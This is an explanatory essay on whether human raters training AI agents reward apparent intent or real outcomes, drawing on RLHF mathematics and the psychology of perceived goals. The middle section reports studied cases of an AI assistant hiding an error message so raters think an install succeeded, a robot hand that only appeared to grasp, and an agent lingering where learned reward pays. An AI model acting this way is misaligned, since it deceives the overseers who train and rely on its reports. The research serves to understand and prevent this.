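# Do Human Raters Reward Apparent Intent or Achieved Outcomes?

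## What human raters see and what they are asked to judge

Many AI agents learn partly from human raters, who watch short recordings of an agent at work and pick the better one. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the raters pick, so it matters whether they reward what the agent gets done or what it appears to be trying to do.

A dog on a lead is straining towards a steak on a picnic table. It has not touched the steak and may never reach it, but anyone walking past would say that the dog wants it. If people watched two short videos, one of this dog and one of a dog lying in the grass, and had to pick the dog that is better at getting steaks, most would presumably pick the first, although neither has eaten anything. We cannot tell why from the choice alone. They might be crediting the effort, or they might expect the lead to slip. If the camera angle is poor, they might think that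 the dog already has the steak in its mouth.

### From two clips to a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect more reward. Someone has to decide what earns reward. In a video game, the score is often good enough, but for other tasks the rule for assigning reward is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where an agent may well satisfy a rough rule without doing what people want. The paper's method relies on human judgement instead.

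In their procedure, the agent starts by acting at random. The software shows a rater two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The rater picks one, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare (the software leaves those pairs out). A neural network called the reward model learns to predict the picks by giving each moment of behaviour a number. The agent trains on these numbers as if they were a game score, and the process repeats with clips of its new behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 picks. The picks took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience.

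The raters in these experiments therefore judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. If raters tend to favour one sort of behaviour, the reward model will tend to extend that preference to the many moments no person looked at. The database stores only the two clips and the rater's choice, so the reward model is trained without the rater's reasons.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

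The reward model needs a rule that links its numbers to the raters' picks. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons, and it is still standard: *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses it in a system where a model that reads images and text stands in for the human rater. Write R<sub>A</sub> for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the moments of clip A, and R<sub>B</sub> for the same sum over clip B. Then

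$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose a robot arm is meant to pick up a block. In clip A it reaches towards the block, and in clip B it swings about over the far end of the table. It touches nothing in either clip. If the reward model currently gives three moments of clip A the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, totalling 1.5, and three moments of clip B the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, totalling 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is e<sup>1.5</sup> / (e<sup>1.5</sup> + e<sup>0.5</sup>), or about 73%.

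The percentage depends only on the gap between the sums. Sums of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, while a gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

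Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model to fit the rater's choice. If the rater picks clip A, A's sum rises relative to B's. The agent then gets slightly more reward for reaching towards the block, even though the agent has not lifted it off the table.

The sums include only the reward for each moment inside the clip. Researchers call such a sum the partial return. The formula therefore assumes that the rater scores what happens in the clip. It has no term for what the rater expects to happen next or for what the agent seemed to want. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, called the assumption flawed, and it is easy to construct cases where it fails.

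Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Every step costs one point and the treasure pays a large sum. One clip shows a short move to the left, away from the treasure, at a cost of one point. The other shows a longer move that brings the robot closer, at a cost of two. The robot reaches the treasure in neither clip, so the sums are −1 and −2, and the formula gives the move *away* from the treasure the same 73% as before. Few people would choose like that, unless they believed that the grid wraps around and that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, next to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its partial return plus a value for the position in which it ends:

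$$\text{score} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here r is the reward for each action in each position, and V is the rater's estimate of the final position's value, which can be wrong.

The better evidence that real raters look ahead in this way comes from the human choices that Knox and colleagues collected in a delivery game. Partial return predicted those choices less well than a formula that also accounted for how good the starting and ending positions were. Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 experiments, in which the learned rewards came to favour behaviour that usually comes before a reward. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports this effect in robotics runs whose 1,400 labels came from a program that compared the true rewards inside the two clips. The program had no foresight, so a reward model can apparently learn to anticipate rewards without raters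 who look ahead.

If raters do look ahead, the reward model may come to treat a step on the way as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in a world of three places: a waiting area that gives no points, a doorway where the agent loses one point per step, and a prize room that gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting area. If the prize is 20 points and the average wait is 100 steps, a sensible agent earns 19 points per round of about 102 steps, or a little under 0.2 points per step. Suppose the learned reward instead gives one point per step for standing in the doorway, because raters liked seeing agents there. Standing there forever then earns about five times as much learned reward as going round for the prize, but it loses one point of true reward at every step, which is the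 worst possible result.

The example needs a prize that the agent cannot revisit often and a doorway where it can linger, and many tasks have neither. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied a related error in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, in which raters judge how well the agent chose but the training method assumes that they added up rewards. They found the error fairly harmless if one specific pitfall is avoided, because the learned reward then gives the agent frequent hints towards good behaviour.

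### What happened, what the rater thinks happened, and what the agent seems to want

The *achieved outcome* is what the agent brought about. The *believed outcome* is what the rater thinks the agent brought about, given what the rater could see. The *apparent intent* is the goal the rater thinks the agent is pursuing, whether or not the agent has it. In the example of the dog on the lead, the achieved outcome is that the dog gets no steak, the apparent intent is to get the steak, and the believed outcome depends on what the passer-by can see. If a hedge stood between the passer-by and the table, the passer-by might believe the dog had stolen the steak, although nothing about the dog would have changed.

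*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who judges the outcome they believe occurred, which may differ from the outcome achieved. The rater sees only part of what happened (partial observability), forms a belief about the rest, and compares two recordings by the total reward expected under that belief. In the paper's example, an AI assistant tries to install graphics software by typing commands. The installation fails in both recordings, but in one the assistant has sent the error message to a place where the user will not see it.

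Suppose a working installation is worth 4 points and a failed one 0, and a rater who sees no error message thinks success is 75% likely. The rater then values the recording that hides the error at 3 points and the one that shows it at 0, so the formula predicts that the rater will prefer the hidden failure 95% of the time. Since both installations failed, the rate should be 50%. Apparent intent doesn't explain the preference in this example, because the assistant is visibly trying to install the software in both recordings. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, then with unlimited comparisons the standard method favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater. OpenAI's team encountered a similar case with a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

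A rater has to infer all of this from cues. Psychologists who study judgement call this situation the lens model. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises it, a judge cannot observe an object's qualities directly and infers them from signs that relate to those qualities in complicated ways. An arm moving towards a block, for example, may suggest a purpose or a coming success, and a rater with a few seconds per pair has little reason to distinguish the two.

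How much a rater can infer depends on the length of the clip. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated a simulated hopping robot in clips of up to 200 time steps, because clips of 50 steps were too short for them to assess its behaviour. *VLM-AR3L* instead has its stand-in rater compare single images. These show no motion, so that rater cannot reward the way an agent moves.

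The question raters are asked also matters. OpenAI described the 2017 raters as choosing the clip "closest to fulfilling its goal", although the written instructions told them to judge by events in the clip. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) has people prefer the clips that are "closer to the intended goal". In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model compares two agents in a racing game by how well they are "achieving or making progress towards" the goal. A rater who prefers a near miss to idleness under such wording is answering the question as asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed only the question in a grid game and found that people's choices shifted slightly.

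### Three accounts of the same rating

Suppose raters favour an agent that tried to reach the goal but failed. On the *intention account*, they credit the agent for trying, and would still do so after learning that it failed. On the *mistaken-result account*, they care about results but misjudged this one, so their preference should disappear once they see what happened. On the *decision account*, they judge whether the agent chose well given its situation, regardless of whether luck helped or hurt the result. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the rating screen can influence which they do.

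The table gives the rating that each account predicts if it is the whole story. Real raters may well mix them.

| Motion | Result | Can the rater see the result? | Intention account | Mistaken-result account | Decision account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Success | Yes | High | High | High if the agent chose well |
| Goal-directed | Failure | Yes | High | Low | High if luck was to blame, low if the choice was |
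| Aimless | Success | Yes | Low | High | Low |
| Aimless | Failure | Yes | Low | Low | Low |
| Goal-directed | Either | No | High | High, because the rater assumes success | High if the agent chose well |
| Aimless | Either | No | Low | Low, because the rater assumes failure | Low |

When the result is hidden, raters cannot tell success from failure, so the two share a row. In those rows, the accounts predict largely the same ratings. Finding that raters like purposeful movement when they cannot see the outcome therefore does not show that they reward intentions. Very short clips have much the same problem because they often stop before the outcome is clear, and a rater who cares only about results has to guess.

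Ratings are more informative when raters can see the result. If they still score a purposeful agent highly after watching it fail, that counts against the mistaken-result account. If they score an agent highly when it blunders but succeeds by luck, that counts against both the intention and decision accounts. A researcher can also show the same clip twice, first with the result hidden and then with it revealed, and check whether the rating changes. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a similar method for training, in which people give feedback after seeing a simulation of what followed instead of relying on their own prediction.

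The intention and decision accounts are harder to separate, because an agent that heads for its goal is usually also choosing sensibly. Separating them requires an agent whose aim is obvious but whose method is bad, such as a robot that walks straight at its target and into a wall with an open door beside it. Chance also helps, because it lets a good choice end badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when every action's effect is certain, a clip's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible play from the same start) ranks clips from the same start exactly as their expected results do. Ratings alone then cannot separate a rater who judges decisions from one who correctly looks ahead to results.

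## How people see goals in moving shapes

On the intention account, raters credit an agent for trying. They must therefore see an attempt in a few seconds of motion, often by something with no face and hardly any body, such as a character in an old video game or a simulated robot arm. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people readily see goals in moving shapes. It is harder to establish whether seeing a goal changes what people believe happened or which clip they would pick.

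### The 1944 film

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They animated the moving shapes by shifting cardboard cutouts slightly on a glass plate between exposures. The two triangles bump into each other repeatedly, the disc enters the rectangle, the large triangle follows it in, and the disc and the small triangle eventually leave together. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chases" to describe the scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

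In the first experiment, 34 undergraduate women watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. The instructions did not mention people or purposes. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 of the women told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight while she gets out of the way.

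At one point the large triangle moves about inside the closed rectangle and does not get out. All 33 of these viewers wrote that it was shut in and trying to escape, so they described an attempt even though it did not succeed.

In the second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked them questions such as what kind of person the large triangle was. Thirty-five described it with a word like "aggressive" or "mean", and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Thirty-four said that the large triangle broke the house at the end because it was angry that the other two had got away. Because the women had been told to treat the shapes as people, their answers don't show how often viewers would do so unprompted, but they do show that viewers agree closely about motives once they look for them.

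Another 44 women watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, and another was about a couple arguing over a child. Reversing the film apparently reduced agreement about what the characters wanted more than it reduced the tendency to see them as people.

Heider and Simmel moved their shapes to tell a story, which limits what we can learn from the film about ordinary motion. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* repeated the exercise 75 years later with 32 new videos and 66 participants, who again wrote about emotions and intentions without being asked to. How much they did this varied widely across participants and videos. But these videos also followed social plots, so researchers needed simpler displays to find out which movements produce the impression.

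### Which movements look purposeful

Animacy perception means seeing a moving thing as alive, or as acting on purpose, because of how it moves. In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman found that a single dot on a dark screen could look alive if it changed its velocity once. *Motion context and animacy* replicates the result: the impression grows stronger the more the dot accelerates and the more sharply it turns. A likely reason is that nothing else on the screen could have pushed the dot, so it seems to move by itself.

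Putting a motionless rectangle on the screen can weaken the effect. If the dot changes velocity just as it reaches the rectangle, observers tend not to see the change as intentional, even when the dot leaves at an angle that no ordinary bounce would produce. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) varied the surroundings in three experiments, starting with a single stationary dot near the moving one. They found that surroundings could make a dot look more or less alive, and that the more alive it looked, the more intentional its actions seemed. A robot arm's swerve may therefore look purposeful or accidental depending on what else is on the table.

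Another cue is turning to face a target. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) had people steer a disc around a screen full of darts that moved at random. In some displays every dart kept its tip pointed at the disc, and people had the strong impression that a pack was hunting them. In others the darts stayed at right angles to the disc and appeared to drift. When the task was to avoid the darts, people did up to 40% worse when the darts pointed at the disc. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2015), in *The automaticity of perceiving animacy*, call the perception of pursuit false because the darts' paths were random in both displays. A robot arm could presumably create the same impression by keeping its gripper pointed at a block without getting closer to it.

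Some shapes on a screen really do chase each other. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) measured how obvious a chase is by the angle by which the chaser may stray from a straight line to its target. Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, turn this angle, the "chase subtlety", into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{directness} = \frac{180^\circ - \text{chase subtlety}}{180^\circ}$$

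Varrier and colleagues showed people six-second animations of two dots and asked them to place each one on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing". The animations had seven levels of directness, a measure of how closely the chaser heads toward its target. At a directness of 1, the chaser always heads straight for the target. At 0.5, it may stray by up to 90 degrees to either side, and below that it sometimes moves away from the target.

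Directness affected the answers, but people differed in how much of it they needed before motion looked like a chase. These differences were stable when people repeated the task about ten weeks later. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022), a report on an earlier study at the same university, also describes people disagreeing about which displays are social. Two raters can therefore watch the same clip and disagree about whether the agent has a goal. A reward model trained on one person's choices, like the one used to teach a robot to backflip, may also learn that person's threshold for seeing a goal.

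These cues make a shape appear to have a goal. Observers then have to infer what that goal is, which researchers model as inverse planning (working out which goal would make the observed actions sensible).

### Ignoring the darts

A developer who worries about apparent intent could tell raters to ignore it and judge only the result. Whether people can follow this instruction depends on how automatic the impression of intent is. In most of the older experiments, participants had to attend to the shapes because their task was to describe or avoid them.

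Van Buren and colleagues had 40 people move a disc with a computer mouse to collect small "food" dots as fast as possible, while 13 darts and a circle moved at random in the background. They told participants to ignore the darts, which were irrelevant to the task. In one third of the trials the darts pointed at the participant's disc, in another third they stayed at right angles to it, and in the rest they pointed at the circle. The last condition matters because the darts are just as coordinated but appear to be hunting something else.

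People took longer to collect the food when the darts pointed at their own disc, with an effect size of d = 0.34 compared with either control. (Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.) The overall test across the three conditions fell just short of statistical significance, so the team repeated the experiment with 80 new people. This time the overall test was significant and the slowdown reappeared, with effect sizes of 0.26 and 0.25.

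Performance suffered only slightly. Each person spent roughly five and a half minutes collecting food, and van Buren and colleagues put the total difference at a few seconds at most. They conclude that people cannot *completely* override the influence of shapes that seem alive, which is about as much as the data support. The experiment also used one kind of goal, an apparent threat to the participant, and measured speed with a mouse. A rater who compares two robot arms is under no threat and has time to think. Telling raters to ignore how purposeful a clip looks would probably remove most of the influence in easy cases, but it may not remove all of it.

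### Misplacing a reaching hand

The goal people attribute to a movement can also alter what they report having seen. In *Perceptual teleology*, Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018) filmed an arm reaching across a table for an object such as an apple or a stapler. The hand either went straight to the object or arched over an obstacle. They then edited the videos, removing the obstacle from some arched reaches and adding one to some straight reaches. The hand moved exactly as before, but the arched reach was now wasteful and the straight reach was on course for a collision.

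The 85 participants watched the hand start moving and vanish partway, then touched the screen where they had last seen the tip of the index finger. When the hand arched over empty space, they placed it 8.7 pixels lower than when it made the same movement over an obstacle (d = 0.47). When it went straight at an obstacle, they placed it 5.7 pixels higher than when the way was clear (d = 0.44). Both errors were towards the path that a sensible person would have taken.

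Hudson and colleagues also tested whether the error arose simply because any obstacle on the screen makes people touch a little higher. When they replaced the hand with a motionless shape in the same positions, the obstacle made no difference. The error also grew when participants had to say before each video whether there was an obstacle. It was larger still when they had to say whether the person should reach "straight" or "over", although the evidence for this last increase was borderline. Thinking about the right way to do a task seems to make people more likely to see it done that way.

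Hudson and colleagues also mention a follow-up experiment with 82 participants in three groups. One group watched the hand, another watched a ball that copied the hand's path and acceleration, and the third watched a ball moving in a straight line at constant speed. Across the groups, the errors for straight and arched movements had effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.53. The errors were clear for the hand and for the ball that moved like it, with no detectable difference between the two. There was no detectable error for the ball at constant speed. Moving like a person thus seems to matter at least as much as looking like one, which is relevant to agents that don't have a human shape but have learned humanlike motion.

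People can also pick up the goal from words. In *Observers translate information about other agents higher order goals into expectations*, participants saw a hand next to two objects, such as a donut and a hammer, and heard the person say something like "I'm really hungry!" before reaching. Where participants reported last seeing the hand depended on both the stated goal and the hand's actual path. *You Still Intend to Move* (2026) extends this to a motionless hand. Participants reported the hand as nearer to an object if the person had said "I'll take it" rather than "I'll leave it".

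Raters are in a similar position, because they usually know what the agent is supposed to do before they watch it. If they misjudge the position of a robot's gripper in the same way, they may mistake a near miss for a touch, or a clumsy path for a better one. This would make the three accounts of a rating harder to tell apart. A rater might sincerely judge by results but be mistaken about the outcome because they saw a goal. The same error could make a poor decision look more sensible than it was.

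The errors were small, which is a reason for caution. An error of 8.7 pixels is less than 1% of the height of the screen that Hudson and colleagues used. An error that size could determine whether a gripper appeared to touch a block, but it could hardly make a robot lying on its back appear to walk. The hand also vanished mid-movement, whereas a rater may be able to see where the robot's arm ends up and perhaps replay the clip.

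### Perception or report?

A touch on a screen is still a report, and people can report something other than what they see. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (2026), argue that this explains much of the research on "motivated perception", the idea that people see what they want to see. In one of their experiments, 20 participants followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said whether the first or the second was faster. Half then received 10 cents for each correct "first" and 1 cent for each correct "second", and the others received the reverse.

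The payments strongly biased the answers towards the better-paid dot (d = 0.93). Eye movements gave a separate measure, because the eyes normally follow a dot at the speed the person perceives. Before the payments began, the two measures had a correlation of 0.95. Afterwards the eye movements showed no bias (d = 0.02), so the participants seem to have changed their answers without seeing the dots any differently. With only 20 people, this estimate is imprecise (95% interval −0.42 to 0.46), and a modest change in perception remains possible.

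Motivation also changed where people looked. In another experiment, 60 participants had to detect digits hidden in visual noise, and their eyes drifted towards the location where digits were worth more. They were slightly better at detecting digits there, but the advantage disappeared once Wolf and colleagues accounted for gaze. The team also made 24 people look at particular parts of ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, which changed what they reported seeing. Riddell, Wolf and Lappe (2024) had reached a similar view of motivation in *Self-concordant goal motivation influences how people respond to crowds*, though they also cite a growing number of behavioural and brain studies that support the opposing view.

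The argument may not carry over to the reaching hand. Wolf and colleagues varied what people stood to gain, while Hudson and colleagues varied what the reaching person appeared to be doing, and nobody earned more for placing the hand too low. Three of Hudson and colleagues' findings also count against the argument directly. None of the people they questioned during piloting had guessed that the study was about efficient action. The error also appeared in a different task, where participants only had to say whether a marker shown a quarter of a second later was in the same place as the fingertip. And when a burst of visual noise followed the hand, the error shrank to about a third of its size. Such noise disrupts early visual processing but should not have removed a deliberate habit of answering in a certain way.

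This makes a pure response bias unlikely, though Hudson and colleagues leave open whether the shift happens while the hand is moving or just after it vanishes, when the visual system may fill in the rest of the path. They had no measure, such as eye movements, that didn't rely on people's reports. Varrier and colleagues likewise say that people's answers about chasing dots may come from perception, from a strategy for judging, or from both.

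The distinction matters less for training an agent than for psychology, because the reward model learns from the rater's choice, and a biased report does the same damage as a biased perception. It matters more for fixing the problem. If raters see the outcome correctly but answer a different question, clearer instructions might be enough. If they look in the wrong place, directing their attention to the block instead of the gripper may help. But if the motion changes what they see, they need a second camera angle or a measurement of where the block ended up.

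### Do people like motion that has a goal?

None of this shows that people favour an agent because it seems to have a goal. The most direct evidence for that comes from *Good intentions* (Nguyen and van Buren, 2025), which starts from the idea that seeing goals makes behaviour easier to predict. If your friend is walking to a store to buy eggs, you can predict the route much more easily from the wish for eggs than from the forces acting on their legs. Things that are easy to process tend to feel pleasant (psychologists call this ease *fluency*), so people should enjoy watching motion that looks goal-directed.

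In 10 experiments, observers watched a dart or an ellipse that kept turning to stay lined up with a moving disc, which gave a strong impression of purpose. They also watched a control display in which the shape moved identically but faced away from the disc or pointed 30 degrees to one side of it. Observers consistently preferred the goal-directed version. Another 10 experiments tested implicit associations instead of asking people what they liked, and the results matched.

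The controls largely rule out the explanation that people simply like smooth or regular motion. A dart that always points 30 degrees to the side of the disc turns just as far and as smoothly as one that points straight at it, and a simple rule predicts its direction equally well. Nguyen and van Buren also report that symmetry does not explain the preference. A general liking for things that look alive does not explain it either, because observers preferred the goal-directed shapes to darts that pointed wherever they were heading, which looked alive but aimless.

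This last comparison matters most for ratings of AI agents. An untrained agent often moves in a lively way without making progress, and the experiments suggest that people would rather watch one that is visibly pursuing a goal. This preference apparently holds even when there is no task. A dart that faces a disc has neither succeeded nor failed, so viewers have no result to misjudge, and the mistaken-result account explains little here.

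Nguyen and van Buren's explanation is that a goal makes motion easy to predict and that people enjoy the ease. People may therefore like these displays without valuing intentions for their own sake. An aimless agent might be just as pleasant to watch if its movements were predictable enough, and an agent with a clear goal might lose its appeal if its path were erratic. However, Nguyen and van Buren infer the ease from the liking, so the explanation needs a separate test. Researchers could ask observers to guess where the dart will point next and check whether they most like the displays they guess best.

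Even if the explanation is right, ease does not always lead to a good rating. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) review how fluency affects evaluations. They agree that fluency usually feels good, but its effect on a judgement depends on how people interpret the feeling and on what they want. A clip that is easy to follow may please someone who wants certainty but bore someone who wants novelty. A rater could also take the ease as a sign that the agent is competent, or set it aside as irrelevant to the task.

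We also don't know how strong the preference is. Nguyen and van Buren seem to have published the work only as a conference abstract, which gives neither the number of observers nor the size of the effect. Twenty experiments with consistent results are good evidence that the preference exists, but they don't show whether it would outweigh a visible difference in outcomes.

### From liking a display to picking a clip

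Nguyen and van Buren measured which shapes people like to watch. A rater giving training rewards answers a different question, such as which clip comes closer to the goal, and can give a high rating to an ugly movement that achieves it. Liking a display affects training only if it influences that answer.

Suppose apparent purpose adds 0.2 to a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. When neither agent has achieved anything and the clips are otherwise equal, the rater picks the purposeful one 55% of the time instead of 50%. Now suppose the aimless agent has reached the goal by accident, which is worth 3 points. The rater picks it 94% of the time, compared with 95% if apparent purpose had no effect. A weak preference for apparent purpose would therefore act as a tie-breaker and rarely overturn a clear result.

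Ties may be common, though, especially early in training, when an agent seldom succeeds. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn a preference as small as 55 to 45. An agent rewarded for facing the block may then learn to lift it sooner, or it may keep facing the block without lifting it, like the agent that stood in the doorway instead of going for the prize.

The psychological experiments don't show how much apparent intent affects ratings of performance, because participants never rated how well an agent did a task. Researchers could measure this by showing people pairs of clips, one of a shape that pursues a target and visibly fails, the other of a shape that wanders and visibly succeeds. One group would say which clip they prefer to watch, and another would say which shape did the task better.

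## How observers work out a goal from a path

A woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use an example like this in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to introduce a theory of how people infer a goal from a movement. In their theory, people have a rough idea of how a sensible agent would travel to each place it might want to reach. They compare the path they see with these imagined paths and favour the goal whose path fits best.

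A rater watching a clip presumably infers the agent's goal in a similar way. The theory is precise enough to identify the information this requires, which does not include whether the agent succeeds.

### From a goal to a path

Inverse planning starts with ordinary planning, which works out what an agent would do if we already knew its goal. Baker and colleagues describe this with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, where each action leads, and the reward or penalty it brings. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

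In their mazes, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. The agent can stand still or move one square in any of eight directions, unless a wall blocks it. Each move carries a penalty proportional to its length, 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one. Standing still also carries a penalty of 1. The penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is to take the shortest route without pausing.

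Neither people nor robots always take the shortest route. The theory therefore has the agent choose better actions more often, but not every time, according to a formula called a softmax:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here Q<sub>g</sub>(s, a) is minus the agent's expected total cost if it takes action a in state s and then continues to goal g. β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the best action. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with an agent choosing between actions instead of a rater choosing between clips.

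Suppose the goal is three squares east along a corridor. If the agent goes straight to the goal after its first action, the total cost is 3 if it first steps east, 4 if it stands still and 5 if it steps west. With β = 1, the agent steps east 67% of the time, stands still 24% and steps west 9%. With β = 2, it steps east 87% of the time.

### From the path back to the goal

An observer has the opposite problem, because they can see the actions but not the goal. Bayes' rule turns the calculation round:

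$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The last term is the prior, or how likely the observer thought each goal was before the agent moved. The term before it is the product of the softmax probabilities for all the steps. The result is the posterior, or how likely each goal is given the steps the observer has seen.

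Suppose an agent could be heading for A or B, and both are equally likely at first. It takes three steps, each with probability 0.6 if the goal is A and 0.2 if the goal is B. The three steps together have probability 0.6³ = 0.216 under A and 0.2³ = 0.008 under B. The posterior probability of A is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.008) = 27/28, or about 96%, up from 75% after one step and 90% after two. The agent has not reached either goal yet and may still be far from A.

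If a trapdoor now opens and the agent falls through it, the posterior for A is still 96%, because it measures only how likely A is to be the agent's goal. To estimate the chance that the agent gets to A, the observer also needs to know how often agents heading for A arrive. If half of them do, the chance is about 48%. A rater who skips this step and treats near-certainty about the goal as near-certainty about the result would fit the mistaken-result account, while one who keeps the two probabilities separate and still rewards the agent for heading towards A would fit the intention account.

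The rater's prior matters too. A rater who knows the task, and so starts out 90% sure that the agent is pursuing A, reaches the same 96% after one step. Telling raters the task may therefore make even a very short clip look purposeful.

### Three experiments with mazes

Baker and colleagues tested the theory with 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals, and a wall extended up from the bottom edge between the dot and the corners that held A and B. The participants, 16 people at MIT, heard that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species on its way to a goal. The animation paused before the dot reached any of the letters. Participants then picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were relative to it.

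In some mazes the wall was solid and in others it had a gap. When the dot went round a solid wall, people thought A and B were about equally likely goals, since an agent heading for either would have to go that way. When the wall had a gap, the same detour made B look much less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through it. People apparently considered the paths the dot had not taken.

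The team compared people's answers with four models. In the single-goal model, the agent has one fixed goal and every detour is a mistake. In the changing-goal model, the agent sometimes switches goals along the way. In the subgoal model, the agent may pass through another place before going on to its final goal. In the last model, a simple rule of thumb, the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards.

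In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched complete paths that ended at the goal, then predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

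| Model | Judging the goal during the path | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does surprisingly well in the first two experiments, because the dot is usually moving towards its goal. It fails when the latest moves fit two goals equally well. In one such case, people still thought A nearly twice as likely as B, because the dot had earlier ignored the gap in the wall. A clip of one or two seconds shows little of this history, so raters may often have to rely on the latest direction, even if they could use more of the path.

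No single model fits best in every case, which might look like a weakness of the theory, because any path can look sensible if the observer invents enough stops. A generous rater could excuse a pointless detour by supposing that the agent had some reason for it. Baker and colleagues answer that complicated goals have a lower prior probability, so observers need more evidence to infer them. People seemed to require that evidence in the third experiment, where they inferred a subgoal when a detour was long and became surer when several paths from different starting points passed through the same square.

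These correlations are impressive, but the task was easy in ways that a rater's task may not be. Participants knew that the dot was an intentional agent, and in the first two experiments the possible goals had labels. Averaging the answers also hides any disagreement between people. As in the studies of moving shapes, participants didn't have to say how *well* the agent was doing.

### Attempts that fail

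People can also infer goals from failed attempts before they are two. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed five unfamiliar toys to 40 children aged 18 months. One toy was a small dumbbell that came apart if you pulled hard enough. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart and complete a similar act with each of the other toys. Another ten saw only failed attempts. With the dumbbell, the adult tugged three times, and each time one hand slipped off the end. The adult gave no sign of failure in words or facial expression.

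Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failed attempts completed 4.0 of the five acts on average, compared with 3.8 for children who had seen the acts succeed. Two control groups, who saw either no demonstration or an adult handling the toys without attempting the acts, averaged 1.2 and 1.0. The children who saw only failed attempts had evidently worked out what the adult was trying to do.

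There is good evidence that the toddlers could have copied the slipping hand instead. In the control group that watched an adult handle the toys, nine of the ten children imitated at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements. Toddlers seem to copy an adult's movements unless they see a goal behind them, in which case they copy the goal.

In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers fail to pull the dumbbell apart. Of those who watched the person, 60% pulled it apart themselves, compared with only 10% of those who watched the device. This seems to conflict with Hudson and colleagues' study, in which adults made similar errors about a reaching hand and a ball that moved like one. But the ages and tasks differ, and a toddler might see what a machine is doing without wanting to finish the job for it, so the result is weak evidence about adults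 who rate robots.

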